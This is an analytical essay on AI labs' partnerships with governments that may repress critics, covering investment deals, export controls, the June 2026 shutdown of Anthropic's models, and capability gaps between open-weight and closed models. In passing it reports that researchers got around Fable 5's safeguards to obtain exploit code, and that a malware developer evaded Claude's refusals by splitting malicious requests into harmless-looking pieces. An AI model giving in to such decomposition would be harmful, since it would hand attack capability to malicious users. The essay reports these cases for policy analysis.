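Anthropic faced the question of influence in 2025, when it needed capital. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reported that Dario Amodei had told staff the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and called it "a real downside", but he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

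The memo was about taking money from Gulf governments and did not propose giving them special access to Claude. Amodei wanted the investment to be narrow in scope and purely financial. This was the main safeguard, and it is meaningful because a shareholder without a board seat or a product agreement has no formal say over who may use the model. It protects less against informal pressure, which an investor that might join the next funding round can apply without any contractual rights.

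Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its principles. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* described the memo as part of a wider retreat from ethics by companies that need money for data centres. Two months after WIRED's report, Anthropic announced its ownership rule for customers. A minority stake in Anthropic would give a Gulf government much less control than the majority stakes covered by that rule, but it raises a similar worry about pressure.

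### Anthropic in Rwanda

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with the government of Rwanda. Anthropic will help the health ministry with plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The agreement also includes an earlier education project, with 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers and AI training for public servants. Government developers will get Claude, the coding tool Claude Code, training and API credits.

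Human Rights Watch has accused Rwanda's government of threatening and attacking critics abroad, which the government denies. The health project and the teachers' licences would be of little use for targeting critics. The developers' access is riskier because they can use a coding tool to build almost anything. The Iranian unit behind Arman, for example, had Claude build a web interface for its files on citizens. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which institutions' developers will take part, or whether the police and intelligence services are excluded.

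The announcement promises "responsible deployment" and respect for "local autonomy" but describes no audits, limits on use or conditions for ending the agreement. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, is similarly general about responsible and human-centred AI. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would forbid the developers from building surveillance tools unless a separate contract changed the rules. A published list of participating agencies would let Rwandan exiles and outside experts check that the project stays within the ministries it was meant for.

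### Leverage after the deal is signed

A lab has influence over a partner if losing the model would hurt the partner and the lab can afford to leave. Suppose a ministry pays a lab $50 million a year and nothing else connects them. The lab can credibly threaten to leave. Now suppose the same government hosts a tenth of the lab's computing power and is considering a $5 billion investment. Leaving over the ministry's conduct could cost the lab far more than the contract is worth, and the government knows this.

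OpenAI's position in the UAE now resembles the second case. The Emirati side has agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres, and OpenAI has said the Abu Dhabi cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. OpenAI cannot move that cluster to the US once it is running. While OpenAI was signing the November agreements, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

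A ministry's fees would rarely make it a "crucial" relationship for a lab under the UN Guiding Principles, but supplying a large share of the lab's computing power might. A lab that rents data centres from a government it also serves may therefore give itself a reason to keep serving that government when it finds abuse.

The partner depends on the lab too. Data centres are worth less without a good model to run on them, and an excellent model will be ordinary in two years. A lab can therefore put pressure on the partner by withholding its next model, without disrupting anything the partner already uses. This works only if the lab keeps control of the model. The Abu Dhabi permit system runs on machines inside the UAE, through an OpenAI service. If OpenAI operates that service itself, it can probably switch it off, but the government physically controls the buildings.

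Anthropic has less to lose in Rwanda, where it is supplying credits, licences and training and its business does not depend on local revenue. It could therefore threaten to stop supporting one agency's developers while continuing the health project. The threat would have little effect if those developers could easily switch to another coding tool.

A lab usually has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the government still wants the announcement and the lab does not yet rely on the money. That is the time to name the agencies that may use the model, ban surveillance of critics at home and abroad, and secure a right to audit. The lab can also keep its access contracts separate from its investment and data-centre deals, so that suspending a police account does not put a funding round at risk.

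### Whether labs have enforced their conditions

The clearest example of a published condition restraining a government comes from the United States. In 2025 Gizmodo, citing Semafor, reported that the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement felt held back by Anthropic's ban on surveillance. Anthropic kept the ban even though it annoyed the Trump administration. Later, in the dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic also kept its last two prohibitions, but it lost the department as a customer and so lost any influence over how the department used AI.

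OpenAI then signed its own contract with the department. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could reach an agreement with similar limits when those limits had ended Anthropic's negotiations. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by an OpenAI employee, argues that people paid too much attention to the contract's wording and that how the two sides carry it out matters more. It adds that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden's leaks. If both points are right, outsiders can learn little about a partnership from its published terms.

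Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it restricted or ended a partnership in the Gulf or Rwanda over human rights concerns. Most of these agreements are less than a year old, and the partners may have kept to the rules. The labs may also have refused requests in private, or failed to notice abuse. It is reasonable to hope that the labs influence these governments from inside, but there will be little evidence of it until they publish more.

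Anthropic has acted against a Gulf state in other circumstances. About a year after Amodei decided to seek Emirati investment, the company banned the accounts behind the UAE influence operation and publicly attributed them to Emirati officials. This is some evidence that the prospect of Gulf money does not keep a lab from speaking out. But those officials had no contract with Anthropic, and it gave up far less by closing their accounts than it would by suspending a signed partnership.

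## Leaving the decision to export-control authorities

Anthropic and OpenAI are unelected companies that decide for themselves which governments to take on as partners. Supporters of the fourth view think this is the basic mistake. They argue that supplying a strategic technology to a foreign interior ministry is an act of foreign policy, so the lab's own government should decide which states may buy it.

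Voters can remove a government if they dislike its decisions, whereas a lab's managers answer mainly to shareholders. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that firms are becoming the gatekeepers of strategically important technology even though their commercial incentives do not always match public goals. Governments also know more about other governments than labs do. The US Commerce Department consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications, whose officials can draw on embassy reports and intelligence. Those officials may know which police unit holds political prisoners, which a lab's compliance team would have to guess.

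A legal ban also binds competitors. When Anthropic stopped serving the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, OpenAI and Google could still supply them, but a licence requirement would have covered all three. A legal ban would also help a lab that had come to depend on a customer for investment or data centres, because the lab could cite the law as its reason for refusing.

Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, conceding that a lab's own judgement should not always be final. In June 2026, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. The statement was about dangerous models rather than abusive customers.

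Leaving the decision to export-control authorities assumes that they control sales of AI model access. American and European export laws take human rights into account, but they were written with physical equipment and specialised software in mind.

### Licences for police equipment

American controls on crime-control equipment are the oldest of this kind. An exporter needs a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, to send items such as polygraphs, fingerprint analysers, police restraints and voice-print equipment to most countries, though many close allies are exempt. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Congress suspended these licences for China.

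In October 2020 BIS changed the test for granting a licence. Its officials had previously considered whether there was evidence that the importing government had violated human rights. They now consider whether there is a risk that someone will use the item to violate or abuse human rights, including through censorship, surveillance, detention or excessive force. The new test suits a state whose agencies differ, because officials focus on what a particular buyer will do. It also covers private buyers.

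The amendment extended this test to most items that need a licence for some other reason, if the buyer could use them specifically to abuse human rights. For example, exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE requires a licence, so BIS can consider repression there when it reviews an application, even though the chips are controlled for military reasons. In November 2025 Commerce authorised sales of tens of thousands of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and to Humain in Saudi Arabia. The conditions it announced covered security and reporting.

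The human rights test applies only when the exporter needs a licence. The crime-control list covers specific types of product, and general-purpose language models are not among them. An American company that exported something like the voice-recognition component of Lakana 360, the Malian surveillance platform, might well need a licence. But the consultant who built Lakana 360 used Claude to write the software, so no finished surveillance product left the United States.

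BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which needs no public consultation and takes effect immediately, so it can stop a sale quickly. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government does not publish these letters, which often precede broader public restrictions. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from buyers that may be involved in weapons programmes, but not usually to prevent repression.

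### Xinjiang's police and NSO Group

Commerce acts against repression mostly through the Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive controlled American items without a licence. Commerce often refuses these licences. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listed company may still sell its own products, and the list does not restrict anything outside the export regulations.

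In October 2019 the US Commerce Department listed 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, including the regional Public Security Bureau and 18 local bureaus. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. A lab assessing individual customers could use this listing directly, since Commerce named both the agencies responsible and the firms that equipped them. Hikvision and the regional bureau were still on the list in 2025.

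In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, and Candiru, a smaller Israeli vendor, to its Entity List. It had concluded that both supplied tools to foreign governments, which used them against journalists, activists, academics and officials. American investors bought control of NSO in 2025, but the company was still on the list at the start of 2026.

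The NSO decision shows that Commerce will sometimes act against a company from a close ally. But Commerce listed the vendor and not the governments that had chosen the targets, so those governments could still buy American software. In 2023 BIS amended its rules to confirm that protecting human rights anywhere in the world is a reason for listing an entity. It added Nicaragua's national police at the same time, having listed Myanmar's home affairs ministry in 2021 after the military coup. The police forces and interior ministries it has listed for repression have belonged to states on bad terms with Washington.

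### How Sandvine got off the list

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the traffic passing through a telephone or internet company's network. An operator can use it to relieve congestion, but also to block a news site or secretly redirect one person's browser to a page that installs spyware.

Citizen Lab reported in 2018 that devices matching Sandvine's were redirecting users in Turkey to spyware and helping to block websites there and in Egypt. Sandvine disputed the findings. In 2020 the company cancelled a contract in Belarus after reports that the government had used Sandvine equipment to block websites during protests over a disputed election. In 2023 Citizen Lab investigated attempts to infect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former Egyptian member of parliament who planned to run for president, and again found signs of Sandvine's equipment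 in the network.

The US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024, saying the company had supplied Egypt with technology used for mass web monitoring and censorship and for targeting political figures and human rights activists. American suppliers could no longer sell controlled items to Sandvine without a licence, which was a serious problem for the company because it relied on American technology.

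Sandvine soon had new owners and leaders. In September it said it would focus on serving democracies. It had already left 32 countries it considered non-democratic and was leaving 24 more, including Egypt. It also brought in human rights expertise, consulted civil society, and promised to spend part of its profits on protecting rights online. Commerce removed the company from the list in October 2024, about eight months after adding it. Sandvine has since renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

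The government got a much bigger change in eight months than critical research had in six years. It accepted Sandvine's agreement to leave 56 countries altogether, instead of having the company review each telephone company in Egypt, for example, and keep the harmless ones. Ordinary operators in those countries therefore lost a supplier along with the censors. Leaving a country altogether may be the only safe option for equipment installed deep in a national network, because the supplier cannot easily see what the operator does with it.

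When a company leaves a country, the products it has already sold stay there. Sandvine could end support and stop sending updates, but Egyptian operators could keep using its devices as long as they worked. An AI lab would have the same difficulty withdrawing a model that runs on a customer's own servers.

### The proposal to cover foreign police

The Entity List names buyers individually, so a government can easily get around it by creating a new agency or buying through a contractor. In July 2024 BIS proposed a more general rule that would have required a licence to send "foreign security end users" in certain countries any item on the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of sensitive products.

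The proposed definition covered bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from national ministries to municipal police stations. It also covered organisations that performed these functions for them, including data centres, forensic laboratories and prisons. It excluded fire and ambulance services. The surveillance contractors in the labs' threat reports could have met this definition even though they were private companies.

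BIS accepted public comments until the autumn of 2024, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without adopting the rule. A related part of the package would have extended an existing control on military intelligence agencies to civilian ones. Commerce was still relying on the older military wording in June 2026, so it had apparently not adopted that part either.

Even if BIS had adopted the proposal, it would have covered police only in countries that the United States treats as sponsors of terrorism or has placed under an arms embargo or other embargo. These include China, Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Nicaragua, but not Mali, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda or the UAE.

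### The European Union's surveillance rule

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which has applied since September 2021, deals more directly with repression. Article 5 covers "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's control list. These are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

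An exporter needs authorisation if its national authority tells it that such an item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. This notice resembles an "is informed" letter, except that repression is the stated ground. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require authorisation when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a purpose. Article 5 has no list of embargoed countries, so in principle the same rules apply to a ministry in Abu Dhabi as to one in Minsk.

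The European Commission published non-binding guidelines in October 2024 that clarify several terms in these rules. Surveillance is covert if the people affected cannot readily perceive it. A product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. An exporter is "aware" of a harmful purpose if it has positive knowledge of it, so a possibility is not enough. The guidelines also recommend that exporters review the product, the buyer and the buyer's record, and look for warning signs.

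By these definitions, a general-purpose language model would rarely qualify as surveillance technology, because its developers did not design it mainly to watch people in secret. It might qualify if a European lab turned it into a tool that matched intercepted calls with a national identity register. The guidelines do not treat facial recognition as surveillance technology in every case, but software that analyses stored video may qualify if its makers designed it for covert use.

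National authorities apply Article 5, so its effect depends on how active each one is. They also have to decide whether renting a hosted model to someone outside the EU counts as an export, which the regulation does not clearly settle. An American lab that serves an Egyptian ministry from computers in Virginia would normally be outside the EU's rule in any case.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government showed it was willing to control access to a running model. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an order to keep both from foreign nationals. The models share an underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

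The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code.

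Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of institutions and their foreign employees. It also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 institutions, all in the United States, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5.

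Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It had also trained a new filter, which in more than 99% of cases blocked the technique Amazon had reported. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for the time being.

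None of this had to do with how governments treat their critics. A weakness in a model's cyber safeguards prompted the order, but the legal ground was slightly different. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Lutnick cited the danger of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials were also reported to be worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this report came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

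The order did little to protect dissidents. A security contractor already using an older Claude model could keep using it, while exiles and rights groups lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. The EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

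Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence because an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it was unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

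The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. The word naturally describes sending a copy of the model abroad, but less naturally describes a computer in Oregon answering a question from a user in Nairobi. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the dangerous information it might produce, and any use of the running model.

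The case is strongest for a model's weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary customers who use a model through Anthropic's API never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, because under the "deemed export" rule, giving such an employee controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to the employee's home country.

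Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for building a cyber weapon. By this reasoning, working attack code written by a model might need a licence, while its translation of a birthday card would not. Commerce did not make this argument. It controlled the two models as a whole and did not identify the items that their outputs might help someone build.

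The broadest theory, that any use of a model is an export, is the hardest to defend. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

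Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule does not treat sharing that version as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should count for more.

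BIS's own past advice also weakens the case. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user does not receive the software or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill, which was still pending in June, suggests that BIS does not already have that authority.

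No court has ruled on whether Commerce exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again, and another lab might comply for the same reason Anthropic did, which was Lutnick's threat of prompt criminal and civil penalties.

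The doubt about hosted access also matters for the Entity List. If BIS's older position is right, NSO needs a licence to receive certain American servers but can probably rent an American model without one. Economic sanctions are broader because they can prohibit services. The Treasury has sanctioned Xinjiang's regional police bureau, for instance, so an American lab could not lawfully serve it. NSO was not under such sanctions when BIS added it to the Entity List, and most repressive agencies are on neither list.

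### The November rule on remote computing

A new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

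In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, BIS uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, not specifically AI that surpasses human beings. An executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so a "super intelligence semiconductor" is an AI chip.

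The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit combines the speed of a chip with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A company can train or run a substantial model with that many chips, but a state security bureau needs only a tiny fraction of one chip's time to get daily briefings on dissidents from a hosted model.

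The rule does not directly regulate access to models. A lab does not need a licence under it just because a foreign ministry sends prompts to Claude or ChatGPT. A Chinese technology group that used a lab's API on an enormous scale might raise the question of whether the lab's data centre was indirectly providing it with computing power, but an ordinary government customer would not. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services but not entirely overturned it.

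The rule loosens control of models in one respect. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, removing the separate export classification that rule had created for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights can still be subject to the general regulations, so a lab would probably need a licence to install a model on a listed agency's own computers, but it might not need one for an unlisted interior ministry in a friendly country.

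That is unfortunate, because labs can supervise so little of an on-premises deployment that an export control would be most useful there.

BIS justifies the new rule by citing the danger that advanced AI will help with weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, but it does not list domestic repression. The rule may still make it harder for some companies that supply China's police to obtain computing power, though it exempts the commercial recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

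### Controls and foreign policy

Export controls can achieve things that a usage policy cannot. Sandvine pulled out of 56 countries to get off the Entity List, whereas a customer that breaks a lab's terms usually risks only losing its account. Export controls also make it easier for labs to refuse a customer, because a competitor cannot lawfully take the sale instead.

Published rules and listings have this advantage, but the June order was a private letter to one company. OpenAI received no such order, though it released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The digital rights group EFF argued that the administration had repeatedly singled out Anthropic for arbitrary treatment, and the company's dispute with the Department of War gave people reason to suspect this. The government defended the order by saying that it had a specific warning about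 a specific model and had asked for a voluntary fix before acting.

Foreign policy affects removals from an export-control list as well as additions. In 2020 the Commerce Department listed a forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security over abuses in Xinjiang. In November 2023 it removed the institute as part of an agreement in which China promised to help restrict the fentanyl trade. The deal may have saved American lives, and a government is entitled to weigh those lives against the value of a sanction. But the institute, unlike Sandvine, did not have to show that it had changed. An AI lab that relied on the list to identify abusive agencies would have had to treat the institute as acceptable as soon as it was removed.

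Commerce also suspended its Affiliates Rule during a trade truce with China. Such reversals are legitimate in diplomacy, where a restriction is more useful if the government can trade it away, but they are a poor guide to whether a police force has stopped pursuing exiles. A lab's policies can also change suddenly, and for worse reasons, as supporters of leaving the decision to governments may point out. But a lab that sets its own minimum standard can at least keep it when the government relaxes its rules.

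Another problem is that the authority issuing the licences is part of a government that also buys AI. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June 2026 instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. An administration that objects to such limits at home may not be eager to require them of a partner abroad. It could still require them, since countries routinely hold foreign police to standards they do not apply to their own, but the labs would be unwise to count on it.

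The abrupt shutdown also harmed governments with no record of abuse. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, which helped persuade even its European allies to spend heavily on their own system.

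### What a licensing system would need

Many critics of the June order did not object to controls as such. Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs them. A government can ask whether the model lets an adversary do something it could not do with other available tools, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic assumed the first approach when it argued in its defence that other models could do the same thing. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before a capability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

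Neither approach works well against repression, because repressive agencies mostly use models for ordinary office tasks. BIS could not learn from testing a model's capabilities that an officer was using it to keep a file on a bishop. End-user controls are more promising because they depend on who is buying and for what purpose.

Congress could build such a system largely from existing drafts. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, and the 2024 proposal contains a workable definition of a security agency. If Congress or BIS also placed frontier models under export controls, Commerce could require a licence for a lab to serve a country's interior ministry but not its health ministry.

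The Atlantic Council recommends safeguards that would suit this system. It wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model and to provide a notice period and a right of appeal. Before issuing an emergency order to suspend public access, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. These proposals address cyber risk, but they would also help a ministry wrongly accused of repression and exiles who wanted to know why officials had granted a licence.

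Someone would still have to choose which countries need a licence. If Congress kept the list from the 2024 proposal, the intelligence service that commissioned Lakana 360 could buy without one, and so could the Emirati officials behind the fake NGO. Requiring licences for security agencies worldwide would cover both, but BIS would then also have to review applications from Danish and Japanese police forces. It could deal with those quickly through a general exemption for countries with independent courts and a good record, much as its crime-control rules already exempt close allies.

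Under current law, a lab often needs no licence to serve a foreign security agency through an API. In most of these cases, no official has examined the agency or approved the sale. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the lab would still have to make its own assessment. It could ask the State Department about the agency before signing, and treat a serious warning as a reason to refuse even if the sale would be legal.

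## Whether refusal keeps the capability from a government

A lab that refuses a security agency protects the agency's targets only if the agency cannot get similar help elsewhere. Supporters of the substitution argument think it usually can. The agency might buy from a rival lab or download an open-weight model that no company can later take away. If the replacement is nearly as good, the agency will keep the same files on the same people, and the lab will have given up the fee and any chance to set conditions or notice abuse.

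Some of the labs' cases fit this argument. ChatGPT refused to plan the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. Some users also use models from several labs at once. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was using Claude to mass-produce posts about Kenyan politics.

Other cases suggest the opposite. Chinese police units and a state security bureau used Claude even though they could have used free Chinese models, and the Iranian propagandists used it even though they needed foreign phone numbers and VPNs to reach it. Habit may explain part of this, but people seldom go to such trouble for a tool they could easily replace.

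### How far open-weight models trail

The newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares when the leading open-weight models and publicly available closed models first reached the same scores on a general index of AI ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but a refused government could not have bought access to those.

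How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The online essay *How far behind are open models?* notes that such comparisons may somewhat overstate the gap, because the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run and testers usually run more closed models.

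Open-weight models seem to trail further in cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

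That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

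In the second test, the models attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

An agency that wants to break into an exile's email would notice this difference. But the tests did not cover reading messages, linking accounts or writing dossiers, and AISI warns against judging other abilities by cyber results.

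The two institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but paying customers normally get the models with safeguards on. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, though the developer got further by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who holds a model's weights can often train its refusals away. For the most blatant tasks, a repressive agency may therefore find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

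### Locating people from fragments

The tests most relevant to civil society are in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). The company tested how well its own models and several open-weight ones could identify and locate people.

One test used 200 sets of invented social media posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, and sort people into categories such as targets and bystanders. Anthropic scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's matches that are right) with recall (the share of the true matches that it finds):

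F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model proposes ten matches and eight are right, its precision is 0.8. If there were 16 true matches to find, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. F1 penalises both a model that flags everyone and one that finds almost no one.

Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium sets. It fell behind on the hard ones, where the data was noisier and the invented people had hidden their identities better. If real cases follow the same pattern, refusing a government frontier access mainly protects people who already take precautions. An inexperienced protester who uses the same nickname everywhere is exposed whether or not the government has that access.

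In another test, the models had to say where each of 6,000 real photographs was taken, without searching the web or seeing location data. In a third, they had to estimate where each of 1,697 Twitter users lived, using a week of that person's posts and a restricted search tool. The table compares two Claude models with Kimi K3. It also includes a weapons test from the same study, in which the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle.

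| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: median error | 37 km | 181 km | 385 km |
| Photos: share placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Posts: median error for a user's home | 20.1 km | 21.7 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone software: share of launches that hit | 13% | 20% | 1.6% |

The median errors for photos make Kimi K3, an open-weight model, look much worse than it would be in practice. Police looking for someone in hiding gain little from an estimate that is 181 km off instead of 385 km, because they need a nearly exact location. Out of 1,000 photos like these, Mythos Preview would place about 237 within a kilometre, Opus 5 about 180, and Kimi K3 about 167.

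For written posts, the differences are smaller still. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the Twitter users within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something like a dormitory, a street or a local venue, and another 17 had left clues such as dialect, slang or local sports teams. Anthropic thinks most of the other 23 were lucky guesses. A patient officer could have found many of the 95 without AI, but it would have taken up a lot of the officer's time. In the account-linking test, a typical set of posts ran to 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes.

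The tests have important limits. The invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, and Anthropic suspects that its restrictions on searching hid some of the best models' advantage. Anthropic did not measure how much any model would help a real surveillance team. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that closed models with safeguards are better than Chinese open-weight ones. However, its finding that Kimi K3 nearly matches Claude at locating people from text is easier to believe because it runs against that interest.

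### Help with building and help with running

The drone results suggest that frontier models have a much larger lead in difficult engineering. Writing guidance software differs from building a surveillance platform, but both require a model to write and debug a complicated program.

The consultant relied on Claude to engineer Mali's Lakana 360 platform, but the platform ran on local models. Those models were apparently good enough, though the intelligence service may also have wanted to keep its data away from a foreign company.

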